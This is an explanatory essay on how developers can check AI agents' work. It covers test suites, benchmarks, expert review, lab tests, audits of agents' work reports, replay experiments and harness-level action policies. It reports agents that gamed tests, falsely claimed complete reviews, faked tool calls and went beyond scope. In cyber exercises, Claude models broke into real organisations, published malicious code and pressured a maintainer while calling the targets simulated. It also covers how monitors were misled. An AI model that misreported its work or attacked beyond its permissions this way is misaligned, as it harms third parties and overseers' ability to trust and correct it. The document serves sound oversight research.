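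Differential testing means giving the same input to two programs that should behave alike and investigating any differences. Nobody has to work out the right answer beforehand, so a computer can generate a huge number of inputs. Philipp used this method on the two checkers for certificates like the one above. They agreed on all 14,555 cases, including about 3,200 that they were supposed to reject, though the testing also exposed six differences in how they read files. If the programs disagree, at least one is wrong, but the test doesn't show which. Agreement is weaker evidence because both programs may contain the same mistake.

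The method suits rewrites especially well, because the old program can serve as the specification. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a large one. Bun, a program that runs and packages JavaScript code, has more than 22 million downloads a month. Anthropic bought it in December 2025. Sumner, who created Bun and works at Anthropic, used an unreleased version of Claude Fable 5 to translate 535,496 lines of code from the language Zig into Rust. Up to 64 copies of the model worked at once, and the job took 11 days in May 2026. Anthropic then had to decide whether to accept its own model's work on its own product.

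The decision rested largely on a test suite that predated the rewrite. The suite was written in TypeScript, a different language from either version of the program, so the same tests could run on both. It compares a program's behaviour with recorded expectations rather than with another program's live output, so this was not strictly differential testing. But those expectations described how the old Bun behaved, so passing the tests was evidence that the new one behaved the same way. On Linux the suite makes about 1.39 million comparisons in 60,624 tests.

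In the first full run, 972 test files failed, and two days later 23 were still failing. Before merging the new code, Sumner waited until every test passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor, and confirmed by hand that the tests were really running. Sumner also reports that nobody skipped or deleted a test. This matters because the model had already taken a shortcut when Sumner asked it to get the code to compile, replacing functions that would not compile with empty placeholders. Compiling is a weaker check than testing because an empty function compiles but should fail any test that needs it to do something.

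Even so, Sumner lists 19 known regressions, things that worked in the old version but broke in the new one. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In one case, a necessary step was inside a debugging check, which Zig always runs but Rust leaves out of release builds, so the code worked in debug builds but not in the released version. In another, a placeholder value that the model had left in the code cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded the new limit. The test suite evidently missed these regressions, even though it contained more than a million comparisons.

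A reference program also has its own errors. The translation carried over an old mistake in which the code read one place past the end of a list, and the lower limit on file names meant users could run into it. By Sumner's count, the new version also fixes 128 bugs in the last Zig version. A rule that the two programs must behave identically would treat some of those fixes as faults, so somebody still has to decide which differences are improvements.

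Sumner's team kept testing after the merge by adding fuzzing, in which a program generates unusual inputs and looks for crashes. They ran Bun's parsers 100 billion times, which led to about 15 proposed fixes. The model's work before the merge, which included writing, reviewing and repairing code, cost around $165,000 at list prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year. Neither figure includes the years of work that went into the test suite, and a developer without such a suite could not have accepted a million lines of new code on the same basis.

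### What passing tests leaves open

Most programming assignments require something new, so there is no old program to compare with, and it may not be clear what the finished work should do. *SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) tests agents under these conditions. The benchmark has 101 assignments, each in a different real software project. An agent starts with a brief description and joins a simulated company with 26 colleagues, each of whom knows only part of what the work requires. The agent has to find out the rest, write the code and submit it. Hidden tests then check the result.

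In *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* (Cornelißen, 2026), the two leading models passed about 63% of the tests for new behaviour, but GPT-6 Astra completed only 8 of the 101 assignments and Claude Opus 5.5 only 7. No other model completed more than one. An assignment counted as complete only if all its tests passed. The assignments were large, with model solutions that add nearly 3,000 lines of code on average, and agents had eight hours for each.

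Simple arithmetic explains some of the gap between 63% and 8%. If an assignment had six parts and an agent got each one right 63% of the time, independently of the others, it would get all six right about 6% of the time (0.63^6 ≈ 0.06). But this can't be the whole explanation. In another of the benchmark's experiments, the researchers gave GPT-6 Astra all the requirements at the start, and its share of passed tests rose to almost 79%. By the same arithmetic, it should have completed about 24% of the assignments (0.79^6 ≈ 0.24), but it completed exactly as many as before. Most of the assignments apparently contained something the model could not do even with full instructions.

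A high test pass rate is therefore poor evidence that work is finished. A payroll program that passes 63% of its tests, or even 95%, may pay no one correctly if the failures are in the tax calculation.

The results also show why relying on an agent's own tests is risky. Claude Opus 5.5 usually asked the right colleague, but it obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. When a colleague asked it to wait, it failed to follow up in 153 of 450 cases. An agent can't write a test for a requirement it has never heard of, so its own tests could all pass while more than a third of those requirements were missing. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build on their own earlier code over 5 to 15 steps, similarly found that failing agents had often checked their work only against their own expectations. Models often passed individual steps, but the best one solved 18.5%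 of the tasks.

Agents in SWE-CoWork also changed or deleted test code in 15 of the 94 assignments that explicitly forbade changes to existing tests. Some of these changes may have been innocent, but the developer would no longer have been running the tests it had chosen.

Another language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, played the colleagues in the experiment. Real colleagues might explain themselves better or worse, which would affect how well the agents could gather requirements. This matters less for the trial in which the agents received everything at the start and still completed no more of the work.

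### Testing the tests

A test suite can also pass incorrect work. SWE-bench, an established benchmark, gives agents real problem reports from software projects and runs tests on their repairs. According to *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (2026), two audits found that in many of the apparent successes, the solution had leaked to the agent or the tests were too weak to tell a correct repair from an incorrect one. Once the auditors removed these cases, success rates fell by more than half. The programmers had written those tests to confirm one particular repair and had no reason to anticipate all the wrong repairs a model might try.

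A developer can measure this weakness before relying on a test suite. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) describes a benchmark of 100 tasks whose graders were themselves tested. Each grader had to give full marks to a known good solution and none to the original program or to a change that did nothing. Nearly half of the tasks also included trick submissions, some lazy and some deliberately deceptive, which the grader had to classify correctly. These included valid solutions written in a different way, because a test that accepts only one correct approach is also faulty.

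Mutation testing automates the same idea. A program makes small deliberate errors in working code, such as swapping "greater than" for "greater than or equal to", and counts how many the tests catch. In Philipp's farm, agents had written tests for the software that reads arithmetic problems, and all the tests passed. An independent review then introduced 18 errors, and the tests missed 15. Three of the missed errors could have let a false answer through. It took 101 new tests to catch all 18. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) describes a system that turns records of real programming sessions into benchmark tasks and refines its tests in a similar way.

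These methods measure how well a test suite detects the errors someone thought to plant, but not whether it would catch violations of an unwritten requirement, such as a sick-pay rule that only one person in the accounts office remembers.

### Expert review of mathematics

A proof written in ordinary mathematical prose can't be checked by running tests. A mathematician has to read it, unless someone translates it into a language such as Lean. The Decoder's *Deepmind's research AI occasionally solves what humans can't* reports what happened when Google DeepMind had proofs from Aletheia, its mathematical research system, checked this way on a large scale. One part of Aletheia proposes a solution, another looks for errors, and a third revises the attempt. This repeats until the checking part accepts a solution or the system runs out of attempts.

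In December 2025 the researchers ran Aletheia on 700 problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed and that a public database listed as unsolved. They could clearly grade 200 of the answers:

| Verdict | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally wrong | 137 | 68.5% |
| Correct, but not an answer to the intended question | 50 | 25% |
| Correct, and an answer to the intended question | 13 | 6.5% |

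Aletheia is now a year old, so these rates should not be taken as a measure of current models. The same system had scored 95.1% on 30 Olympiad-level problems whose answers were already known. A developer that relied on that score to decide how closely to check the Erdős solutions would have accepted many false ones.

Aletheia produced the 50 correct but useless answers, which the researchers call "mathematically empty", by interpreting each question in a way that made it trivial and answering that version correctly. A formal proof checker would have caught false steps in the 137 wrong answers, but it could have accepted all 50 of the empty ones, much as Philipp's checker accepted Sundance's valid proof of the wrong problem. To reject them, a reader has to know what Erdős was asking. This is less work than checking a long proof, but it takes expertise that a proof checker can't provide.

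Experts can miss errors too. Gemini Deep Think, the model behind Aletheia, found a serious mistake in a cryptography paper that human reviewers had overlooked, and independent experts confirmed it. Fixing an obvious fault can also leave a less obvious one. Once Aletheia could search the web, it invented far fewer references but sometimes misrepresented what real papers contained. Confirming that a cited paper exists would not catch this error, so someone would have to check the paper's contents.

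Easier checks can reduce the amount of work that experts have to review. In a project on gravitational radiation from cosmic strings, the model proposed formulas and wrote programs to test them numerically. The tests eliminated more than 80% of about 600 candidates early. One clear numerical disagreement is enough to reject a formula, although agreement at a few values does not prove it. The researchers also advise dividing a large question into parts small enough to verify, so that a reviewer who finds an error knows which part of the argument to discard.

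### Laboratory tests of protein designs

Even an expert can only predict whether some outputs will work. A biologist can inspect a design for a new protein and judge it plausible, but somebody has to make the protein to learn whether it works. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November 2026, reports laboratory evidence that proteins designed with the company's models bind, or attach, to five target molecules. Many drugs begin to act on the body by binding to a molecule in this way.

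*OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that GPT-6.2 designed the three-dimensional shapes of small proteins. Specialised biology models then supplied the amino-acid sequences (the chains of chemical units that fold into those shapes) and selected which candidates to test. Onava, a protein company, carried out the experiments with OpenAI. Of 322 designs, 35 (10.9%) bound to their targets. This is the success rate of the whole process, and GPT-6.2's designs might have done worse without the selection step.

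The average combines very different results for different targets. *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), from the Japanese site oaoage, reports that 18 of the 35 successful designs were for one target, IL-17A, and only one was for TrkA. Success also depended on the task. When the model redesigned the binding loops of existing antibody fragments, 128 of 182 new sequences (70%) bound. Starting from something that already binds is presumably easier than designing a binder from scratch.

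A success rate of 11% can be good enough for protein design, though it would be disastrous for payroll code. The laboratory needed about nine tests for each success, and it could discard the failures before they did any harm. The low rate is tolerable because the experiment separates good designs from bad ones far better than anyone could by looking at them. RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, had a success rate of 19% in its original paper, but the two figures come from separate experiments, so they are only loosely comparable.

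Computer simulation is much faster than laboratory testing but gives weaker evidence. On MotifBench, which scores protein designs by calculation, 43.7% of the designs from an unreleased OpenAI model met the requirements, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion. Those designs have not yet been confirmed in a laboratory. Simulation helps researchers choose which candidates to make, just as numerical tests help them choose which formulas an expert should read.

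The laboratory result is also partial, because the experiment tested only whether the proteins bind to their targets. A protein that binds to its target may also bind to other molecules in the body, break down too quickly, or have no useful effect. Researchers would need to test specificity, stability, biological activity and safety separately before any of the 35 designs could become a medicine.

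## Checking what a model says about its work and its reasons

A laboratory can test whether a protein binds without asking the model that designed it. For much else, developers rely on the model's own account, including which files it read, which tests it ran and why it did one thing and not another. They can check a report such as the payroll model's message about its tests against the agent's *transcript*, the recorded sequence of its messages, tool calls and tool results. But if the model installs the code on the wrong server and says it thought the machine was a test copy, the developer can't tell from any log whether that was the reason, and has to experiment on the model to find out.

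### Agents that claimed to have read everything

An *overclaim* is an agent's report of work that its own transcript shows it did not do. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) uses a benchmark called OverclaimBench to measure how common overclaims are. In each of the five tasks, an agent must review a collection of files, for example to audit the security of a billing service or to vet a set of mathematical proofs, and report how it chose what to cover. All the files fit into the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, so the agent can read everything. The researchers planted one to four defects in each collection.

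They ran eight commercial models in their makers' programming tools and four open-weight models, which anyone can download, in Anthropic's tool Claude Code. Each model attempted each task 20 times, except for three tasks that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused, for a total of 1,140 runs.

A program then searched each transcript for lines that occur in only one of the files, and counted a file as "touched" if at least one of its unique lines appeared in a tool's output. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.8, read the list of untouched files and what the agent had delivered, and judged whether the agent had claimed a complete review, admitted the gap or not mentioned it.

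| What the agent did | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 366 (32.1%) | 32.4% |
| Left files untouched and admitted it | 152 (13.3%) | 76.8% |
| Left files untouched and did not mention it | 213 (18.7%) | 42.0% |
| Left files untouched and claimed a complete review | 409 (35.9%) | 58.2% |

Agents left at least one file entirely unread in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of those runs, they gave a misleading account, either claiming a complete review or not mentioning what they had skipped. That share ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. More capable models in the same family were no more likely to disclose an unfinished review.

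Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that touched every file. Agents reported 83.2% of the defects whose evidence they had read in full and only 1.8% of the others, so the misses came mostly from unread files. The false claim did not cause the misses, but it hid them. Agents that admitted a gap missed the most defects, but their users knew that the review was unfinished.

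A model's failure to disclose skipped work matters as much as a false statement about it. Grok-4.6 explicitly claimed a complete review in only 8 of its 82 incomplete runs, the lowest rate of the twelve models. In another 54, it did not mention the files it had skipped. A developer that checked only for false statements would have rated it the most honest model in the test.

Splitting up the work didn't solve the problem either. In a further 1,200 runs with six of the models, the researchers either required the agent to delegate parts of the review to subagents (copies that work under its direction) or forbade it to. Delegation increased the share of runs that touched every file. But when a delegated review was still incomplete, the agent claimed it was complete about half the time and failed to disclose the gap 83% to 100% of the time, depending on the model.

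The test for touching a file is lenient. In 17.8% of the runs that touched every file, the agent had read less than half of the lines. Only 19.3% of all runs met the stricter standard of reading every line. Other features of the benchmark probably raised the rates. The researchers made the collections large and scattered the evidence because simpler collections did not reliably produce the behaviour. They also developed the tasks mainly on Claude Opus, which may have made that model's results worse. An AI judge decided what counted as an admission and what counted as an omission, and it could misread a vague sentence. The figures describe long, tedious reviews, and a developer shouldn't assume the same rates for short tasks or newer models.

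### False claims in ordinary programming work

Everyday reports are more accurate than that, but not accurate enough to take on trust. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) randomly selected 500 coding-agent sessions that programmers had agreed to publish. They took one report from each session where they could and compared it with the transcript up to that point. Of the 435 work reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one claim that the records contradicted or did not support, and 57 contained three or more. The researchers did not count a claim as unfaithful merely because nobody had tested it, and they set aside claims that the records could not settle, so the true share may be higher.

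Few of these claims were made up. In a separate set of 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then conceded, only 3.8% misstated which actions the agent had taken. Most, 69.3%, overstated what the work had achieved. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and wrote "Done", but it had uploaded the result to the wrong copy of the project, so the user never got the change they were waiting for. Another reported that a new version was "deployed and healthy" based on a health check of the old version, which was still running.

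A developer could miss errors like these even if it kept perfect logs. The tests ran and the health check passed, so a reviewer who checked only whether the reported actions took place would have approved both reports. The reviewer also has to check whether those actions show that each report's conclusion is true.

False reports take time to sort out. Yang and colleagues traced 286 cases from when the user first saw the report to the last attempt to deal with the problem. On average, this took 4.3 more user turns and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time. The medians were lower, at 3 turns and 5.6 minutes, because a few long disputes raised the averages. Some of that effort went into finishing the work, which somebody would have had to do anyway. These figures cover only false reports that users caught. A false report that nobody challenges takes no extra turns at first, but someone may later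 build on work that doesn't exist.

### Why the published rates differ

A larger study, *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), examined 20,574 sessions from 1,639 software projects. A language model identified episodes in which a programmer corrected an agent or objected to what it had done, and a second pass discarded poorly supported ones. Of the remaining 16,118 episodes, 22.58% involved an agent misreporting its own work.

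| Study | The rate is a share of | What counts as a failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smyth and colleagues | Benchmark reviews that left a file unread | Claiming a complete review, or not mentioning the gap | 80.4% |
| Yang and colleagues | Sampled reports from real sessions | At least one claim that the records contradict or do not support | 37.24% |
| Tang and colleagues | Episodes in which a programmer objected | Misreporting the status of the agent's own work | 22.58% |

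The first rate leaves out agents that finished the job. Across all 1,140 benchmark runs, the misleading share was about 55%. The third rate leaves out every false report that the programmer believed, and a developer should worry about those most. It is also a share of complaints, not sessions, so it doesn't mean one session in five contained a false report.

The evidence that agents' reports are getting worse is weak. Tang and colleagues found that programmers objected less often over time, but that a growing share of their objections concerned inaccurate reports. That share could grow even if agents misreported no more often than before, because they made fewer coding mistakes. Command-line agents, which attract more complaints about reporting than agents built into code editors, also became more common in the data. Within each group, the increase was too small to be statistically significant.

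The second method is the most useful one to copy for a developer that wants to know how far it can rely on its own model's reports. This method uses real work and doesn't depend on anyone having noticed a problem.

### Comparing a report with the record

Suppose the payroll model reports that it corrected the overtime rule, ran the full set of tests without a failure, and left the program ready to install. A reviewer, or a program acting as one, could check the report as follows:

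1. List what the developer asked for. A reviewer who starts from the report will overlook anything the report leaves out.
2. Split the report into claims that could be true or false separately. Here there are at least four: the rule is corrected, the full set of tests ran, every test passed, and the program is ready.
3. Match each claim to a tool record. The record for the tests is the command that started them and its complete output, since a summary or a filtered extract may omit the failures.
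4. Confirm that the record concerns the right thing. If the model changed the code again after running the tests, the results belong to an earlier version.
5. Re-run whatever has no record, or has one that doesn't settle the claim. No log entry could show that the program is "ready", so that claim needs the trial run on last month's records.

Yang and colleagues suggest concentrating checks on the claims that determine what people accept, install or build on. A wrong count of unfinished tasks may do little harm, but a false claim that a security fix is in the live version could leave the system open to attack.

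They also suggest that agents make their reports easier to check by stating, for each result, which version it concerns, under what conditions it holds and what remains untested. One agent tested a plugin against a stand-in for the real program and told the user that the plugin should now start normally, but it hung on the user's next attempt. An accurate report would have said that the plugin had started with the stand-in but that nobody had tried it with the real program.

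The procedure also depends on trusting the transcript. Like the tests, the transcript must be kept where the agent can't alter it, so the software that runs the agent should write it. This is a practical concern. Smyth and colleagues recount an incident in which OpenAI's agents, while trying to cheat on a security test, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, examined roughly 1,300 transcripts and found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96.

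Most of the comparison can be automated. Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector from GPT-6 Astra. It splits a report into claims, compares each with the transcript, and checks for the kinds of error they had found in the disputed reports. As a baseline, they gave the same model the same material and simply asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims. The test covered 2,356 claims from 409 real reports, which the researchers had already judged.

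| | FaithDetector | Plain request |
|---|---|---|
| Share of unfaithful claims found | 87% | 60% |
| Share of alarms that were correct | 91% | 79% |

The plain request missed two unfaithful claims in five. In one report, the agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more entries as the user moves down the page, but the code had a "Load more" button instead. FaithDetector caught this false claim, which the plain request missed. Some of FaithDetector's mistakes came from being too strict. For example, it rejected a claim that an installation had created a certain file because nobody had looked for the file afterwards, though that installation normally creates it.

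The experiment compared two complete procedures, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the list of known errors and how much from going through the claims one by one. The human judgments used to score the detector may also share some of its mistakes. Even at its measured accuracy, FaithDetector misses about one unfaithful claim in eight. It works well as a first filter, but a person should still look at the evidence before anyone uses a claim to decide whether something goes live.

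### An explanation accepted in July and withdrawn in September

Transcripts often also include the reasons a model gives for its actions, either in its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before acting) or in its answers to later questions. These show only what the model wrote. If the payroll model wrote that the server was a test copy, that doesn't establish that it would have stopped if it had known the server was live. Clearer labels would help if the model honestly mistook the server for a test copy, but not if it would have gone ahead anyway.

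Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during security tests. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve hidden information. Anthropic told the models in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left a connection open. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious code in a public software library, 15 outside systems ran it, and the model then entered a security company's database.

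In its reasoning, Mythos 5 kept describing its surroundings as a simulation, and in July Anthropic accepted that explanation, writing that the models had come to believe, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were simulated. It judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software that runs a model during a test). But Anthropic's own post contained reasons to doubt this. Mythos 5 had written early on that publishing the software would be wrong if the internet were real, and had then persuaded itself otherwise. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, had recognised that its target was real and continued the attack.

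Anthropic withdrew the explanation on 9 September. By then it had also found a fourth incident that its first, AI-run search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concluded that Claude's reasoning had been biased towards finding that the internet was simulated, despite considerable evidence to the contrary. In it, Anthropic also regretted making such strong claims about the model's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

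One of the new experiments tested whether Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the tool results from the incident, one at a time and without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly made that judgement at only 1% of its actions. The model could evidently recognise the evidence but explained it away during the task.

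Mythos 5 gave contradictory answers when asked directly whether its actions might affect anything real, so the answers can't all be honest reports of what it believed. Anthropic asked this at many points, cutting the transcript off each time. The model acknowledged possible harm 13% of the time, and 27% of the time when the question was framed as a private note that the operators would not read. When it conceded a small chance of harm, the researchers asked why it was continuing. In 56% of those cases it switched to saying that the environment was certainly simulated, and it stopped or limited what it was doing in only 7%.

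Opus 4.7's answers depended on how it was questioned. It said yes in 75% of samples when asked whether it had permission to attack the real company's system. When asked who had given that permission and whether it extended to a real company, it acknowledged every time that it had none. Follow-up questions like this are useful because they can expose an unsupported explanation. But the acknowledgment is also a self-report, and it doesn't show what the model had assumed when it acted.

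### Replay: change one fact and run the model again

Replaying a transcript can test a model's explanation for an action. The tester cuts the transcript shortly before the action, changes one fact, and lets the model continue. The tester runs the changed and unchanged versions many times and compares how often the model takes the action. If a model attacked a system because it thought the system was simulated, then signs that the system is real should make it attack less often. If they make no difference, the decision probably did not depend on the stated belief.

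Anthropic ran this test on Mythos 5 at the point where it was about to commit to publishing the malicious software. When Anthropic added signs of a real system, the model wrote that its target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%. But it went ahead in about 45% of replays whether the signs pointed to a real system, pointed to a simulated one, or were left unchanged.

The belief still had some effect. When the researchers inserted a line stating that the system was live on the public internet and not a copy, Mythos 5 never published the software by the original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. The July explanation was therefore partly right, since the model stopped once it could no longer doubt that the system was real. But a person who goes ahead while thinking the harm may well be real is reckless, even if certainty would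 have stopped them, and Anthropic now uses the word "recklessness".

Reminding the model of the task's limits also worked, but the effect faded within a few turns. Mythos 5 stopped immediately in 90% of replays when the last message before its next step said that only the systems named in the task were in scope, but it stopped in 40% when it had taken three more turns since the reminder. Anthropic suspects that the model continues a course of action mainly because it has already begun it, a possibility that nothing in the model's own explanations would have suggested.

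Opus 4.7 had acknowledged that its target was a real company, so Anthropic used replays to test whether further proof would change its behavior. When Anthropic inserted a registration record showing that the business had existed for years, the model engaged with the company's system about as often as before (67% of replays, compared with 69%). A notice on the system that access was not permitted reduced the figure to 23%, most of which was only reading, and an explicit prohibition from the operator reduced it to zero. The model's behavior depended on whether it had permission, so a warning that its targets might be real would have been the wrong remedy.

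Replay can also show that good behaviour was partly luck. In the third incident, an unreleased research model stopped its attack after recognising the name of a real company. In July, Anthropic had cautiously taken this as a sign that more advanced models respond more appropriately. When Anthropic replayed the transcript from that moment, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of attempts. With a fictitious company in place of the real one, it never did. So the name made a difference, as the model's reasoning suggested, but it usually would not have been enough to make the model stop.

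The method has weaknesses. An edited transcript may look artificial, and in the longer replays another Claude model had to invent the tool results. A replay also starts mid-task, so a model may misbehave because the transcript already contains misbehaviour. Language models graded most of the results, so a single percentage is less trustworthy than a comparison between two conditions scored by the same grader.

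Anthropic still places the most trust in the model's reasoning and its answers to questions, saying that researchers have more experience interpreting them. That preference is odd after the same kind of evidence misled the company. Reasoning text is a good source of hypotheses, and Anthropic could hardly have designed its replays without it. But when a model's stated reason for acting conflicts with a replay, the replay deserves more weight, because it doesn't require the model to know its own motives or describe them honestly.

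A persuasive explanation can also mislead other checks. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning afterwards and look for sabotage or extreme recklessness. These monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated and the actions as harmless. Visible reasoning is also becoming a less reliable record of how models reach decisions.

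### The same pattern in a British test

In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, published its *Incident Report* on a security exercise it had run 122 times with several models. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some safety filters. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Nine of those were evidently runs of Mythos 5, since Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports nine such cases in the model's 43 runs. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. According to AISI (2026), no real-world harm resulted.

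The model had again reasoned that the people involved were part of the simulation. To test this explanation, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the exercise in a closed environment in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Mythos 5 often gave the same explanation and supported it with invalid arguments. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. AISI found that telling it the target was a real person with no connection to the exercise did not lower the rate of attacks.

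This last result is worse than Anthropic's, because in Anthropic's replays, telling Mythos 5 plainly that the system was real stopped it from taking the original route. The two investigations used different tasks and wording, and the model received the information at different stages. A developer should therefore be wary of concluding from one successful replay that a clear warning will always work. Both investigations found, however, that what Mythos 5 said about its situation was a poor guide to what it would do.

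Järviniemi and colleagues found similar behaviour in other companies' models, though it was most pronounced in Mythos 5. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the institute's replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so some of the improvement may come from models recognising a test and behaving better during it. The researchers advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions the simulation. Otherwise, a model could excuse almost anything it did in a test by writing that it had noticed the test.

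### Whether training can make reports honest

A developer might hope to avoid much of this checking by training its model to report honestly, and there is some evidence that training helps. Anthropic found that biased reasoning had generally declined from one released model to the next, and that adding more training tasks aimed at good conduct reduced it on a test kept out of training. In a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models were also much more likely to acknowledge the bias in the incident transcripts, but those transcripts recorded other models' actions, which may be easier for a model to fault than its own.

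The evidence on models' reports of their work is less encouraging. OpenAI found that an earlier model, o3, made false claims about its own actions, and OpenAI blamed graders that rewarded attempts for looking successful. It responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding the model for admitting failure. Smyth and colleagues point out that the GPT-5.6 models came out after that change and still gave a misleading account in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews on OverclaimBench. This shows that the training was not enough for long file reviews, though it may still have helped, since nobody knows how the models would have done without it. A model may learn to admit that it can't do a task without learning to admit that it stopped a tedious one early.

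The problem may persist because of how models are trained. A grader that sees only the final report can't tell a complete review from a convincing claim of one, and may well score the claim higher than an honest statement that some files remain unread. This matters most on long tasks, where claiming to have finished takes far less effort than finishing, and hardly at all on easy ones, where the model does the work anyway. Smyth and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it would account for the poor results on their tasks.

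The obvious remedy is for the grader to compare the report with the transcript. Yang and colleagues propose scoring the report separately from the work, so that a model gains nothing by exaggerating. The score would also have to penalize excessive caution, or the model could avoid every false claim by saying almost nothing. They warn that a model trained against an imperfect detector might learn to evade it instead of becoming more accurate. Nobody has yet tested the proposal.

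Training could still greatly reduce the work of checking. If it cut the share of reports with a false claim from 37% to 5%, reviewers would find far fewer problems and spend less time on each report. But the developer would still need the transcripts to find the remaining false reports and to know that the rate had fallen.

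## Checking actions before and after they take effect

A developer can discard bad code or a false proof at any point before somebody uses it, so the check on an output can wait until then. An action, however, has effects as soon as the agent takes it. When those effects are easy to undo, the developer can look for mistakes afterwards. When they are not, as when an agent emails the wrong customer, a later check can limit the damage but can't prevent it.

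### Sorting actions by reversibility and reach

A developer can decide when to check an action by asking how hard it would be to undo and whether it affects anyone outside the developer's own systems.

| | Stays within the developer's systems | Reaches other people |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to undo | Editing a draft copy of a program: check afterwards | Changing a price on a public website: check within minutes, or beforehand if many people will see it |
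| Hard or impossible to undo | Deleting the only copy of a database: check beforehand | Sending an email, paying a supplier, giving the police a tip: check beforehand |

A command's name is a poor guide to whether it should be checked before or after it takes effect. Deleting a file does little harm if there is a backup. Reading a file changes nothing, but an agent that has read confidential data and can also send messages may disclose it, and the disclosure can't be undone. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes a proposal that no agent should simultaneously have access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with outsiders.

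Many actions can be undone only for a limited time. The developer can withdraw a faulty payroll program until the wages go out, and can restore a deleted record until the last backup expires. A check made after the action has to finish before that deadline, so a weekly review could come too late for a program that pays people on Friday.

Making an action reversible is often less work than adding an approval step. A mail system can hold outgoing messages for ten minutes, and a database can hide a deleted record for a month before erasing it. When an action can't be made reversible, as with most payments, the Frontier Model Forum recommends that a person confirm it first, though this helps only if the person reads what they are approving.

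### Refusing a step before it runs

A check beforehand compares each action the agent proposes with a policy that states what the task allows, and blocks any action the policy doesn't allow. Software outside the model has to enforce the policy, because the model may not follow an instruction in its prompt. In Anthropic's replays of the Mythos 5 incident, a reminder of the task's limits lost much of its effect within three turns. The Frontier Model Forum also recommends limits that nothing in the model's context can override. It suggests the harness as a natural place for checks, because the agent's actions pass through it.

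Creadore (2026), in *From Proposal to Verified Effect*, describes a harness called Praxa that works this way. The model can only propose an action. Praxa then applies a rule that, in simplified notation, reads:

allow = identity ∧ account ∧ scope ∧ approval ∧ budget ∧ validity ∧ target

The symbol ∧ means "and", so an action that fails any one condition is refused. If an agent proposed to pay a supplier $400, Praxa would check who is asking and on whose behalf, whether the task covers payments, whether somebody has approved this one, and whether the budget allows it. It would also check that nobody has withdrawn the permission and that the supplier is a permitted recipient. The approval applies only to that exact payment, so the agent can't use it to send $4,000.

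A separate program, the broker, holds the password or key for the payment service, and the model never does. The broker carries out only the actions that the policy has allowed. If the model held the password or key, it could contact the service directly and bypass the policy.

### AEGIS: a policy derived from the task

Somebody still has to decide what each task allows. AEGIS, the system that Li and colleagues built to detect hijacked agents on shared supercomputers, gives every agent a *constraint profile* based on its task. A user can write the profile, start from a template, or have a language model draft it from the task description. It covers:

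- data: which files the agent may read or change, and how much data it may handle;
- network: which services it may contact and how much it may send them;
- tools: which programs it may run;
- execution: how long it may run, with how much memory and on which machines;
- data flow: whether information may pass between projects or between agents.

AEGIS then watches the agent's *system calls*, the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file, start another program or connect to a network. An agent has to make a system call to open a file, even one it leaves out of its report. Software on each machine sends a signed record of these calls once a second to a central verifier, which compares them with the profile. Depending on how serious a violation is, AEGIS slows the agent down, cuts off its access to shared files, pauses its job, or ends the job and cancels its credentials.

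The verifier also compares agents with one another. One hijacked agent could leave confidential data in a shared folder and another could send it out, with neither looking suspicious on its own.

Li and colleagues tested AEGIS on four attacks, each of which caused an agent to send out data it should have kept. On a real machine, AEGIS detected every attack in all three trials. In a separate controlled experiment, they switched off parts of the system to see what each contributed:

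| Configuration | Attacks detected |
|---|---|
| Full system | 4 of 4 |
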